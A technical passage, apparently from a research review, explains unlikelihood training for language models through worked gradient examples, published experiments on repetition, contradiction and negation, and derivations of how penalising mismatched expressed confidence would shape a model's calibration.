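In the example, p(c)/(1 − p(c)) is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33.

| | "Obviously" | "I'm not sure" | Unrelated opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Push from likelihood | −0.70 | +0.80 | −0.10 |
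| Push from unlikelihood | −0.70 | +0.47 | +0.23 |
| Total push | −1.40 | +1.27 | +0.13 |

The unlikelihood term doubles the downward push on "Obviously" and strengthens the upward push on the hedge. It also pushes the unrelated opening up instead of down. Welleck and colleagues note that with α = 1 this reversal happens whenever the negative candidate has a probability above 0.5. In general the threshold is 1/(1 + α), so a smaller α makes it rarer. With α = 0.25, the threshold is 0.8 and the push on the unrelated opening in the example is −0.04.

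An opening's probability can rise while its logit falls, because each probability depends on all the logits. Suppose one training step changes each logit by a tenth of its push. With both terms, "Obviously" falls from 0.70 to 0.65, "I'm not sure" rises from 0.20 to 0.24, and the unrelated opening rises from 0.100 to 0.108. With likelihood alone, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.22 and 0.102. In this second case, the unrelated opening's logit falls, but its probability still rises slightly because the logit of "Obviously" falls much further.

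*Straight to the Gradient* (2021) criticizes how the unlikelihood loss affects the target. Under likelihood training, the push on the target shrinks as the target becomes more probable. When the negative candidate's probability is above the threshold, the push exceeds 1 and, for a fixed candidate probability, grows as the target becomes more probable. This is an odd way to learn the target, but it lasts only while the negative candidate dominates. Once the candidate's probability falls below the threshold, the push again shrinks as the target becomes more probable.

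Training changes weights that the model uses for every question, so lowering the logit for "Obviously" after one question will usually lower it after similar questions too, including some that the model gets right. The arithmetic so far leaves out this effect because it treats each logit as if training could move it freely.

### Where the removed probability goes

The unlikelihood term on its own does not specify which token should replace the penalized one. It raises the other logits in proportion to the probabilities those tokens already have, so "I'm not sure" gets twice the increase of the unrelated opening. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same rule for reinforcement learning updates that lower a token's probability, and concludes that the most probable alternative gets the largest increase.

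The gains in probability are more unequal than the pushes. In a small step with the unlikelihood term alone, "I'm not sure" gains about 2.8 times as much probability as the unrelated opening, although it started with only twice as much. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic. All the alternatives gain probability as long as the penalised token has more than half of it. Below that, the leading alternative can gain while the others lose probability.

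The unlikelihood term penalises a confident opening without teaching the model to hedge. It reaches its minimum of zero when the penalised token has no probability, however the other tokens divide the rest. If "Of course" is the second most likely opening after "Obviously", penalising "Obviously" moves most of the removed probability to "Of course". The likelihood term or the model's existing tendencies must determine what replaces the penalised opening.

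Adding "Of course" to the negative candidates helps, but not necessarily at once. Jiang and colleagues point out that with several candidates, the loss can push one of them up. Suppose "Of course" is the opening with probability 0.1 in the example, and the loss penalises it too. With α = 1, the push on its logit is −0.10 from the likelihood term, −0.10 from its own penalty and +0.23 from the penalty on "Obviously", a total of +0.03. The logit keeps rising until the probability of "Obviously" falls below about two thirds.

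Jiang and colleagues propose a different loss, which compares the logits of the negative candidates directly with the target's logit:

loss = log(1 + sum over negative candidates c of exp(logit of c − logit of target))

In the original example, this loss applies a push of −0.78 to "Obviously", +0.78 to "I'm not sure" and zero to the unrelated opening. It pushes up only the target, so it needs a known good token wherever it penalises a bad one, while the unlikelihood loss can use a bad example by itself.

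### Why not simply minimise the log-probability?

Simply reversing likelihood training to discourage a token, by minimising log p instead of −log p, would give a loss with no lower bound. As p approaches 0, log p goes to minus infinity, so training can always reduce the loss further by making an already rare token even rarer.

The push on the undesired token is −(1 − p) under this loss and −p under the unlikelihood loss, so this loss pushes hardest when p is near 0 and the unlikelihood loss pushes hardest when p is near 1.

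| Probability of the undesired token | Unlikelihood loss | Its push | log p | Its push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.61 | −0.99 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.70 | 1.20 | −0.70 | −0.36 | −0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.10 | −2.30 | −0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −0.99 |

The unlikelihood loss pushes hardest against an unwanted token when the model is almost certain to produce it, and the push weakens as the token's probability falls. Minimising log p does the reverse, pushing hardest when the probability is already near zero.

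The derivation by Welleck and colleagues implies that, for every token, the gradient of the unlikelihood loss equals the gradient of log p multiplied by p/(1 − p), the odds of the undesired token. Minimising either loss therefore pushes the model in the same direction, and only the strength of the push differs.

This difference matters a lot once the undesired token is rare. Suppose training has reduced "Obviously" to a probability of 0.01, while "I'm not sure" has 0.29 and a flat "It's" has 0.70. Minimising log p for "Obviously" pushes it by −0.99, the hedge by +0.29 and the flat opening by +0.70. After a step of a tenth of each push, "It's" has risen to 0.709 and "I'm not sure" has fallen to 0.282, so a penalty on overconfidence has made the model hedge less. The hedge has also lost over five times as much probability as "Obviously". The unlikelihood loss pushes in the same directions,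 but its pushes are about a hundredth as large, and no probability changes by as much as 0.0001.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls this the squeezing effect, a term from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. Lowering the probability of an already improbable option shifts probability towards the most probable one, and can make the desired option less likely along with the undesired one. The formula that turns logits into probabilities causes this, so it happens even in a simple classifier. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) predicts that when the effect occurs across many tokens, it concentrates the model's probability on fewer options. The unlikelihood loss also produces the squeezing effect, but it mostly stops lowering an option's probability before the effect becomes serious.

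### Penalising text that the model wrote

The token-level loss considers what the model would write next after text from the training data, usually by people. In use, the model continues its own text, where it may make mistakes that never come up after human text. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level loss, which works as follows:

1. Take the first 50 tokens of a training passage and let the model continue for 100 tokens by greedy decoding.
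2. Check each token the model wrote. If it belongs to a run of tokens that already appeared earlier, make it the only negative candidate at its position. Otherwise, leave that position without a candidate.
3. Compute the unlikelihood loss at the marked positions and update the weights.

If the model writes "the king of France met the king of France" and the check looks for repeated runs of four tokens, the loss penalises all four words in the second "the king of France". It doesn't penalise the first four words, because they weren't a repetition when the model wrote them.

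The sequence-level loss has no likelihood term because nobody has written the correct continuation. To keep the model fluent, Welleck and colleagues used either this loss or the model's original training loss for each update, chosen at random with equal probability.

Expressed confidence needs something like the sequence-level form, because nobody can tell whether opening with "Obviously" was a mistake until the model has finished its answer and someone has checked it. Training would have to generate the full reply, label it as right or wrong, and then penalise the opening if the answer was wrong.

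### Deciding what counts as undesired

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, turned the loss into a general tool by giving each negative candidate its own weight, β:

unlikelihood loss = −sum over positions t, and over candidates c at t, of β(c) × log(1 − p(c))

As before, α sets the weight of this sum relative to the likelihood loss. The trainer also chooses the context, the text to examine (written by a person or by the model) and the candidates at each position. These choices determine what the model learns to avoid, because the formula doesn't define what counts as a fault.

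For words that a model overuses, Li, Roller and colleagues made every token that the model writes a candidate and set

β(c) = model's frequency of c × log(model's frequency of c / human frequency of c)

If a word makes up 2% of the model's text and 1% of human text, its weight β is about 0.014. A word that makes up 0.02% of the model's text and 0.01% of human text is overused by the same factor but gets a hundredth of the weight. Words that the model doesn't overuse get no penalty. Because these weights are so small, Li, Roller and colleagues tried values of α from 1 to 1,000.

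For contradictions, they instead took responses that people had labelled as contradicting the conversation and made every token in them a negative candidate with β = 1. This method needs only a label for the whole response, so nobody has to find the offending word. It is the closest precedent for penalising mismatched responses, since a label such as "confident and wrong" also applies to a whole reply.

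Penalising every token is a blunt method, though. Suppose a chatbot answers the question about the garron, a small horse, with "Obviously, it's a type of lizard", and gives the words these probabilities:

| Word | Probability | Unlikelihood loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously | 0.70 | 1.20 | −0.70 |
| it's | 0.90 | 2.30 | −0.90 |
| a | 0.95 | 3.00 | −0.95 |
| type | 0.60 | 0.92 | −0.60 |
| of | 0.99 | 4.61 | −0.99 |
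| lizard | 0.30 | 0.36 | −0.30 |

The unlikelihood loss pushes down hardest on "of", which is correct after "type", and least on "lizard", the actual error. Good examples containing "type of" would push "of" back up, but when its probability is already 0.99, the likelihood term's upward push is only 0.01.

The choice of candidates also determines whether training changes the model's tone or its answers. Penalising only "Obviously" discourages the confident tone but not the answer "lizard". Penalising the whole sentence discourages both, which may be useful when the answer is wrong. The other kind of mismatched response is a right answer with unnecessary doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's a horse". Penalising every token of that response makes the correct answer less likely, so only the hedge should be a candidate.

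A small α limits the damage to ordinary words. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the loss to every token of wrong maths solutions and suggests an α of around 0.0001. Most tokens in a long solution are ordinary words or symbols that the model rightly expects, and the table shows that the loss pushes those the hardest. The paper's own reason for a small α is weaker. It is that the updates would otherwise explode, because the push on each of the other tokens includes the factor p/(1 − p), which is 99 when p, the probability of the penalised token, is 0.99. But the other tokens then share only 0.01 of the probability, so their pushes add up to just 0.99.

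In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead compute the weight automatically. Two frozen copies of the original model score each solution the model in training generates. One copy is given only the problem, while the other is also given an instruction to reason badly, for example as a careless student. A token's weight is the increase in its probability with that instruction, or zero if there is no increase. For example, a token in a faulty step whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 gets a weight of 0.4, while "of" gets zero if its probability is 0.99 either way. The method doesn't check whether the solution is correct, so it would need another signal to identify unjustified confidence.

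Pei and colleagues also replace −log(1 − p) with 1/(2 − p), which never exceeds 1. The push becomes

−p(1 − p) / (2 − p)²

The downward push on a token is strongest when its probability p is about two thirds and disappears as p approaches 1. This protects punctuation and common words if the weighting fails to exclude them, but it would also make an ingrained confident style harder to correct. If a model opens with "Obviously" 99% of the time on questions it gets wrong, the push is about −0.01, compared with −0.99 under the ordinary unlikelihood loss.

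All these versions require someone to specify which tokens to penalise. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) note in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* that this can be difficult when a separate classifier scores a whole text, for example for toxicity. They therefore add reinforcement learning, which can use the overall score directly.

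## Experiments with unlikelihood on repetition, contradiction and negation

No published experiment appears to have applied the unlikelihood loss to both kinds of mismatched response. Researchers have penalised the same mismatches with other objectives. For example, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses a reward based on the Brier score, and *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) rewards justified confidence and penalises overconfident errors. *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning* (2024) raises a model's uncertainty about wrong tokens, but that uncertainty is in the token probabilities, not in the confidence the model expresses.

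Most of the evidence on the unlikelihood loss therefore concerns other faults and is relevant to confidence only by analogy. One experiment is more directly relevant because it uses the same formula, under another name, to penalise unnecessary doubt.

### A penalty on unnecessary doubt

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a new token meaning "I don't know" to the vocabulary of several language models. They then continued to train the models on ordinary text, without any questions or labels. If the model's most probable next token is wrong, part of the training target moves from the correct token to the new one:

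share moved = 1/2 × (1 − p(correct token) / p(most probable token))

Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of", and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.3. The share for "I don't know" is then 1/2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, so training raises "I don't know" with that weight and "France" with a weight of 0.75.

If the most probable token is correct, Cohen and colleagues add −log(1 − p) to the ordinary likelihood loss, where p is the probability of "I don't know". This is the unlikelihood loss with α = 1 and a single negative candidate. They describe the added term as binary cross-entropy and use it to prevent false alarms, where the model doubts a right answer. They handle the opposite mismatch, confident errors, by changing the target, without an unlikelihood term.

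The largest model they trained was Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023. The table below is calculated from the precision (the share of attempted answers that are right) and recall (the share of all questions answered correctly) they report. The sampling method in the table leaves the model unchanged. It generates several answers, groups them by meaning, and answers only if more than half agree.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
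|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, original model | 52.0 | 48.0 | 0 |
| TriviaQA, sampling method | 52.5 | 24.1 | 23.4 |
| TriviaQA, after training | 52.0 | 19.7 | 28.3 |
| PopQA, original model | 35.5 | 64.5 | 0 |
| PopQA, sampling method | 20.4 | 9.3 | 70.3 |
| PopQA, after training | 20.5 | 5.7 | 73.8 |

On TriviaQA, training removed more than half of the wrong answers without reducing the number of right ones. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, it removed about nine tenths of the wrong answers but also two fifths of the right ones. The abstract calls the loss of knowledge small, which is fair for TriviaQA but not for PopQA. The sampling method did almost as well on both, so the main practical gain from training is that the model needs to generate only one answer per question.

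In a comparison that the paper shows only in plots, adding the unlikelihood term made Mistral-7B say "I don't know" less often on questions that the original model got right, but hardly changed how often it said so on questions that the original got wrong. This is what a penalty on unnecessary doubt should do. Without safeguards, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on "I don't know" everywhere. Cohen and colleagues prevented this with the unlikelihood term and the factor of 1/2 together, so it isn't clear whether the term alone would have been enough.

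Unlike a hedge, the new token replaces the answer. A model that uses it either answers or abstains, and can't give an answer with 60% confidence. Cohen and colleagues don't report calibration error, and they ignored the token when they tested the model on summarisation because it tended to appear unnecessarily in longer texts. A program can easily skip a special token, but unnecessary hedges in ordinary words would be harder to remove.

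### Repetition

The unlikelihood loss was first designed to reduce repetition, which is also the easiest fault to detect. Welleck and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages from articles it had not seen. With likelihood training alone, the model often repeated itself. One continuation about a song with lyrics in several languages alternated between "Spanish" and "Italian" and then repeated "Portuguese" to the end.

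They measured the share of four-word runs in each continuation that repeated an earlier run. A 100-word continuation contains 97 four-word runs, so a score of 44% means about 43 of them were repeats. They also measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to each actual next word. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 25 corresponds to a typical probability of 4%.

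| Training | Repetition, greedy decoding | Repetition, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.6 |
| With token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.9 |
| With sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.4 |
| With both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

Beam search is a decoding rule that keeps several promising continuations at each step (ten in this experiment) instead of only the best one. Under both decoding rules, penalising repetition in the model's own text reduced repetition far more than penalising repeated words in human text. This took 1,500 updates, compared with up to 150,000 for the original training, and perplexity didn't get worse. The same method reduced repetition in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 50.6% to 4.2%.

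The improvement was largely confined to text the model had written itself. When the likelihood-trained model read human text, its top prediction was a recently used word 63% of the time, while the actual next word was one 49% of the time. Sequence-level training alone lowered the model's rate only to 61%. A model can therefore lose a bad tendency in one kind of context and keep most of it in another. This suggests penalising miscalibrated confidence in the model's own answers, because examples of other people's overconfidence might have little effect on how it answers.

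Welleck and colleagues also compared training with changes to the decoding rule, the closest any of this work comes to testing training against inference-time control. Nucleus sampling draws each word from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 0.9. Beam blocking prevents the model from writing the same four-word sequence twice. Judges saw two continuations of a passage and chose the more natural one.

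Language researchers preferred the unlikelihood-trained model to nucleus sampling 83% of the time and to beam blocking 74% of the time. Paid crowdworkers preferred it 59% and 60% of the time, respectively, which was not significantly different from an even split. The researchers didn't know which model had written which text, but they made only a limited number of judgements. So training was at least competitive with these decoding rules and may have been better. However, neither rule resembles a calibrator, because neither uses a learned prediction of where the fault will occur.

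Li, Roller and colleagues found a similar reduction in a chatbot that gave long answers to questions. Repetition within an answer fell from 61.7% to 5.5%, compared with 1.0% in human answers, while perplexity rose only from 21.0 to 21.4. The answers also shared more words with human answers. In 150 comparisons, people judged the new answers significantly better.

These experiments are from 2019 and used models that were small by current standards. They show that the loss can remove a fault that a program can recognise by comparing words. A program can't recognise overconfidence that way, because "It's a type of lizard" may be a fault after one question and a good answer after another.

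### Contradiction

Whether a reply contradicts the conversation also depends on context. Li, Roller and colleagues used labelled pairs of statements from conversations in which people played characters. Crowdworkers had reduced each statement to a simple relation, roughly of the form "I, like, running", and these relations determined whether the second statement followed from the first, contradicted it or was neutral.

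The chatbot trained on pairs of statements, with the first as context and the second as the response. The likelihood loss applied to about 310,000 responses that followed from the context or were neutral to it, and the unlikelihood loss applied to every token of about 110,000 responses that contradicted it.

The test also used pairs with known labels. Li, Roller and colleagues measured the perplexity of acceptable and contradictory responses and counted how often the acceptable one had the lower perplexity, so that the chatbot would select it. Guessing would succeed half the time. The table lists responses that followed from the first statement and came from the same conversation separately from those that followed only according to the relations.

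| Response to the first statement | Perplexity, before → after | Chosen over a contradiction, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts it | 12.5 → 248.9 | – |
| Follows, same conversation | 8.5 → 9.1 | 72% → 96% |
| Follows, by relation only | 17.5 → 26.6 | 41% → 85% |
| Neutral | 36.7 → 39.4 | 18% → 78% |

The original chatbot did much worse than guessing when it had to choose between a neutral response and a contradiction. Li, Roller and colleagues suggest this is because contradictions often repeat words from the statement they contradict, which raises their probability under the model. After unlikelihood training, the typical probability of a word in a contradiction fell from 8% to 0.4%.

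Their examples show that the chatbot had not simply learned to avoid certain words. Training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had already said that they did not like running, but lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when the speaker had said that they did. A chatbot with calibrated confidence would similarly have to make "I'm not sure" more likely after some questions and less likely after others.

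The chatbot learned this from labels for whole responses. In another example, the speaker had worked in real estate for 12 years. A contradictory response repeated the statement almost word for word but changed 12 to fifteen, and its perplexity rose from 3.1 to 17.6. A response with the correct number stayed at about 3.8. Penalising every token is imprecise, as the arithmetic for "a type of lizard" shows, but with enough good and bad examples it can still teach a model a distinction that depends on one word.

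The acceptable responses also became less likely, although the chatbot had been trained to produce them. For those that followed by relation only, the typical probability of a word fell from 5.7% to 3.8%. The chatbot chose them more often because the contradictions had become even less likely. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the better response during preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

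The overlap between good and bad responses seems a more likely cause than the squeezing effect, which the unlikelihood loss mostly avoids. "I love running" and "I despise running" share two of their three words, so penalising every token of one also lowers the probability of the words they share. Two replies that differ only in confidence would overlap even more, since both contain the same answer.

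A harder version of the test used full conversations as context.

| Response to the conversation | Perplexity, before → after | Chosen over a contradiction, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts it | 35.9 → 63.5 | – |
| Follows, by relation only | 23.3 → 21.5 | 66.5% → 89.0% |
| Neutral | 45.1 → 40.3 | 36.8% → 69.8% |

In this version, acceptable responses became slightly more likely, but contradictions lost much less probability than before. The chatbot still ranked a contradiction above a neutral response about 30% of the time. Faults that depend on a long context seem harder to train away than those that depend on a single preceding sentence.

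The comparison lacks a chatbot trained only on the acceptable responses, with no penalty on the contradictions, so some of the improvement could come from seeing more acceptable responses. This probably isn't the main explanation, because most of the change in both tests was a fall in the probability of contradictions, which likelihood training on similar sentences wouldn't obviously cause.

A more serious limitation is that Li, Roller and colleagues measured the probability the chatbot gave to sentences from the data set, rather than counting contradictions in conversations the chatbot generated. A chatbot that gives the data set's contradictions a low probability may still produce others. Similarly, making "Obviously, it's a type of lizard" unlikely wouldn't prove that a model hedges when someone asks about a garron.

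### Negation

BERT often ignores the word "not" when it fills in a blank in a sentence. Given "The capital of Cuba is ___" and "The capital of Cuba is not ___", it may answer "Havana" both times. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) used the unlikelihood loss to correct this. Of the published targets for the loss, this one is the closest to factual error.

The researchers took sentences from Wikipedia and negated them with grammatical rules. A native speaker who checked 100 of the results found 94 correct. Training then penalised the model for predicting the word that the negation should have ruled out. This needed no hand labelling, but the penalised word wasn't always clearly wrong. For example, one negated sentence was "He did not advocate navigational improvements on the Sangamon River." Nobody can tell from this sentence alone whether "improvements"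 is wrong, because it doesn't identify the man and may well be true of him.

Hosseini and colleagues therefore put the original sentence before the negated one, as in "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___." If the first sentence is true, "soul" is wrong in the second. They report that when they trained with the loss but without this grounding sentence, the model did poorly on both ordinary and negated statements. The unlikelihood loss depends on accurate labels, and penalising confident wording without checking the answers would be a similar mistake to leaving out the grounding sentence.

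The model also needed examples in which "soul" was the right word, or it might have learned to avoid repeating anything from the first sentence. In half of the pairs, the second sentence was therefore an exact copy of the first. For these pairs, training penalised any departure from the original BERT's probabilities, a technique called distillation. The researchers also applied distillation to single Wikipedia sentences, to stop BERT from forgetting what it had learned about language.

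They tested the model on negated facts from four collections. The error rate is the share of statements where the model's top prediction was the word the negation ruled out.

| Collection of facts | Original BERT | Distillation only | Unlikelihood and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 8.6% | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| ConceptNet | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| T-REx | 21.4% | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| Google-RE | 3.8% | 4.0% | 1.1% |

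The average error rate fell from 9.0% to 3.9%. Distillation alone reduced it to 8.0%, so about a fifth of the improvement didn't depend on the unlikelihood loss. Distillation accounted for more than half of the improvement on SQuAD and ConceptNet, but it made no useful difference on the other two collections, where the unlikelihood loss produced the whole improvement. Accuracy on the original, non-negated statements hardly changed.

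A lower error rate does not necessarily mean that the model learned the facts. Asked to complete "Charles Nodier did not die in ___", BERT put "Paris" first, which was wrong. The retrained model put "vain" first. This counts as a success because the model avoided the forbidden word, but it had only completed a stock phrase. Similarly, a model penalized for saying "Obviously" could switch to "Of course".

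The improvement also seems to have been fragile. Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned both versions of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another and then tested them on examples with negation. After fine-tuning on a small data set, the retrained version was right 74.5% of the time and the original 65.5%. After fine-tuning on two much larger data sets, its advantage was 1.8 percentage points on one and 0.3 on the other. The researchers suspect that the extra training erased what the model had learned about negation. Mixing some unlikelihood training into the fine-tuning on one of the large data sets didn't help. If calibration behaved the same way, a developer would have to train it near the end or check that later training hadn't removed it.

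### Costs of pushing outputs down

Because the loss doesn't specify what should replace the penalised text, removing one fault sometimes causes another. Li, Roller and colleagues trained a chatbot that answered using passages from Wikipedia and copied them too much. About 44% of the word runs in its replies were copied from the context, compared with 16% in human replies. Penalising copying reduced this to 23%, but repetition within replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. When they penalised both faults, copying fell only to 31%, and repetition fell to 0.9%. The trade-off didn't appear on the data set of long answers, where penalising copying roughly halved repetition as well.

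Their experiment on overused words shows a subtler drawback. They divided the vocabulary into bands by how often people use each word, and compared training with different decoding methods. In the table, the overlap score measures how many words a reply shares with the human reply to the same message.

| | Most frequent words | Medium | Rare | Rarest | Overlap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
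| Human replies | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Likelihood training | 49.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 0.199 | 11.4 |
| Same model, unrestricted sampling | 39.4% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 10.1% | 0.141 | 11.4 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 100 | 43.0% | 33.5% | 16.3% | 7.1% | 0.190 | 12.5 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 1,000 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 0.174 | 14.4 |

With the strongest penalty, the chatbot used the most frequent words about as often as people do. But much of the removed probability went to words of medium frequency, which the chatbot then used too often, and very little went to the rarest words. Perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4. Li, Roller and colleagues call this increase small, but it means that the typical probability of the correct next word fell by about a fifth.

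Unrestricted sampling from the original chatbot matched human word frequencies almost exactly, so its probabilities already had the right mix of common and rare words. The overuse of common words came from a decoding rule that favours likely words. The unlikelihood loss changed reasonably accurate probabilities to make the most likely text look more human. That was sensible for these chatbots, since replies from the unlikelihood-trained versions overlapped more with human replies than those sampled from the original did. It would be less sensible if the aim were calibration, because a model trained until it hedged at the right rate under greedy decoding might hedge at the wrong rate under sampling.

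All the experiments on repetition, contradiction and negation combined the unlikelihood penalty with likelihood training or distillation, so they can't show whether a model would stay fluent if it were trained only on mismatches to avoid.

### How well confidence fits the same conditions

In all three cases the researchers could identify the fault reliably. A program can find repeated words, contradictions can be identified from the relations between statements, and negating a true sentence produces a false one. Faults in expressed confidence can be identified almost as reliably on short factual questions, where Mielke and colleagues labelled both correctness and tone automatically. Their control tokens could also supply good examples to go with the bad ones. Labelling is harder for long answers that are partly right, and people often disagree about how confident a reply sounds.

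A bigger difference is that the evidence of these faults is in the model's input before it generates the next word. The earlier words show that a phrase is a repetition, the conversation shows that a reply is a contradiction, and the grounding sentence shows that "soul" is wrong. When the model answers a trivia question, nothing in the text shows whether the answer is right, so the model has to rely on whatever its internal states contain about its own reliability. Only the experiment with the "I don't know" token required this. The model had some success, but on PopQA it also withheld many answers that the original model had got right.

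The faults in these experiments also had an obvious target probability, close to zero. Once a speaker has said that they dislike running, "I love running" is nearly always a mistake. Confident wording has no such target. If a model gets 70% of a certain kind of question right and can't predict which ones, a confident answer will be a mismatch 30% of the time and a doubtful answer 70% of the time. The loss would lower the probability of confident wording after some of these questions and of doubtful wording after others, and the model would have to use one probability of sounding confident for all of them.

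## What an unlikelihood loss on mismatched confidence would teach

If training penalises both kinds of mismatched response, a model that gets 70% of a set of questions right, and can't predict which ones, should learn to sound confident on those questions 70% of the time. This follows from the formula for the unlikelihood loss. The result doesn't appear to have been published for expressed confidence, so the derivations below are original except where a source is named, and no experiment has tested them.

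### Two wordings

Assume that the model opens every answer with one of two tokens, HI for confident or LO for doubtful. Let q be the chance that its answer is right, and let p be the probability it gives to HI, which leaves 1 − p for LO. After a wrong answer, HI is the mismatch and the loss is −log(1 − p). After a right answer, LO is the mismatch. Its probability is 1 − p, so the loss is −log p. On average the loss is

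−(1 − q) log(1 − p) − q log p

Its derivative with respect to p is (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p, which is zero when p = q. The loss is again the logarithmic score, with the probability of HI replacing the stated confidence.

With only two confidence labels, HI and LO, the unlikelihood loss is equivalent to ordinary likelihood training. Making LO less likely after a right answer is the same as making HI more likely, so the model learns what it would from examples whose confidence labels match whether the answer is right.

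The result assumes that the loss penalises the mismatched wording after every answer, even when the model didn't use it. The sequence-level loss of Welleck and colleagues penalises only text that the model has written, which would give a different result here. If the model samples its openings, HI can be penalised only in the share p of answers where the model writes it, and LO only in the remaining 1 − p. The pushes from the two penalties balance when p²(1 − q) = (1 − p)²q, which makes the odds of HI the square root of the odds of being right. At q = 0.9, the odds of being right are 9 to 1, so the model learns odds of 3 to 1 and says HI only 75% of the time.

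Greedy decoding during training is worse, because the loss then only ever penalises the more probable wording. This pushes p towards 0.5 on every question, however often the model is right. The problem is easy to fix, because a label of right or wrong already shows which wording would be the mismatch, so the loss can penalise that wording even when the model didn't produce it.

### What decoding does to the result

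For example, a model might have a 90% chance of being right on 500 questions and a 20% chance on another 500, and have learned p = q on both. Under sampling, it says HI on 450 of the easier questions and gets 405 of those right, and says HI on 100 of the harder ones and gets 20 of those right. Under greedy decoding, it says HI on all the easier questions and none of the harder ones.

| | HI answers that are right | LO answers that are right | Mismatches among all answers |
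|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 77% | 28% | 25% |
| Greedy decoding | 90% | 20% | 15% |

Both rows use the same training. Greedy decoding gives each group its own wording, while sampling produces both wordings in each group.

Greedy decoding has its own drawback, since it preserves only whether each probability is above or below 0.5. An answer with a 55% chance of being right gets the same confident opening as one with a 95% chance, and a model that is rarely right may never produce a confident opening.

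This also requires the model to distinguish easier questions from harder ones. If it can't, it learns p = 0.55 for every question. HI and LO answers are then each right 55% of the time under sampling, and under greedy decoding the model always outputs HI.

One could read p directly instead of decoding. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, reserve two tokens, H and L, and define the model's confidence as the probability of H divided by the combined probability of H and L. They train this confidence with a squared error, which also has its optimum at p = q if the target is whether the answer was right.

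They prove that, under squared error, sampling a stated number adds exactly the variance of that number to the expected loss. In models that state a numerical confidence, they also tested replacing the sampled number with the average over the model's digit probabilities. With no retraining, this raised the AUROC on maths problems from 0.775 to 0.864 for a model trained only to get answers right, and by 0.01 to 0.02 for two models trained for calibration. Calibration error changed much less. Sampling therefore loses some of the information in a model's probabilities about which answers are right. But readers see the averaged confidence only if a program displays it, so this method doesn't help with the wording of answers.

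### Penalising only confident errors

Penalising only confident errors would teach a model never to sound confident, even if it were right 99% of the time. A developer might choose this penalty because confident errors do more harm than needless hedges. If the model is right with probability q and sounds confident with probability p, the average loss is −(1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0 for every q below 1.

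Ordinary likelihood training on other text can hold this back. Suppose that text sounds confident in a share h of cases, regardless of accuracy, and α is the weight of the penalty. The optimum becomes

p = h / (1 + α(1 − q))

With h = 0.9 and α = 1, the model says HI 82% of the time on questions it gets right 90% of the time, and 50% of the time on questions it gets right 20% of the time. With α = 10, the rates of HI fall to 45% and 10%. The model says HI more often on the questions it is more likely to get right, but how confident it sounds depends on α, and no value of α makes p equal q in general.

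Penalising both mismatches instead gives p = (h + αq)/(1 + α), a weighted average of the habit in the text, h, and the model's accuracy, q. As α grows, p approaches q. Mielke and colleagues suggested penalising both kinds of mismatch, and the second kind is essential to this result.

### Weights set the threshold

A developer can still treat confident errors as worse by giving them a weight w, with a weight of 1 for needless hedges. The candidate weights β that Li, Roller and colleagues added to the loss are a natural place for it. The optimum is then

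p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

which exceeds 0.5 when q is greater than w/(1 + w). With w = 3, greedy decoding gives a confident opening only if the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. A developer who wants a threshold of 90% needs w = 9.

The probability p of HI no longer equals q. With w = 3, the model under sampling outputs HI 75% of the time at q = 0.9 and 44% at q = 0.7. This caution is intended, but anyone who wants to read p as a probability of being right first has to multiply its odds by 3 to undo the weight.

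Mielke and colleagues chose between their control tokens using a cut-off of 0.375, which corresponds to w = 0.6. They could have changed that cut-off at any time, whereas a weight in the training loss fixes it until someone retrains the model.

### More than two levels

When a model states its confidence as a number, a single outcome can't show that the number was wrong. If the model says "80%" and its answer is wrong, the 80% may still have been accurate. Likelihood training on single outcomes handles this badly. If the target is "100%" after every right answer and "0%" after every wrong one, a model with q = 0.8 learns to say "100%" for eight answers out of ten and "0%" for the other two, but never "80%".

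The penalties therefore have to be graded. An obvious choice is to weight each confidence level by β, the squared gap between that level and the outcome, as in the Brier score. Suppose the model can output 10%, 50% or 90%, and q = 0.8.

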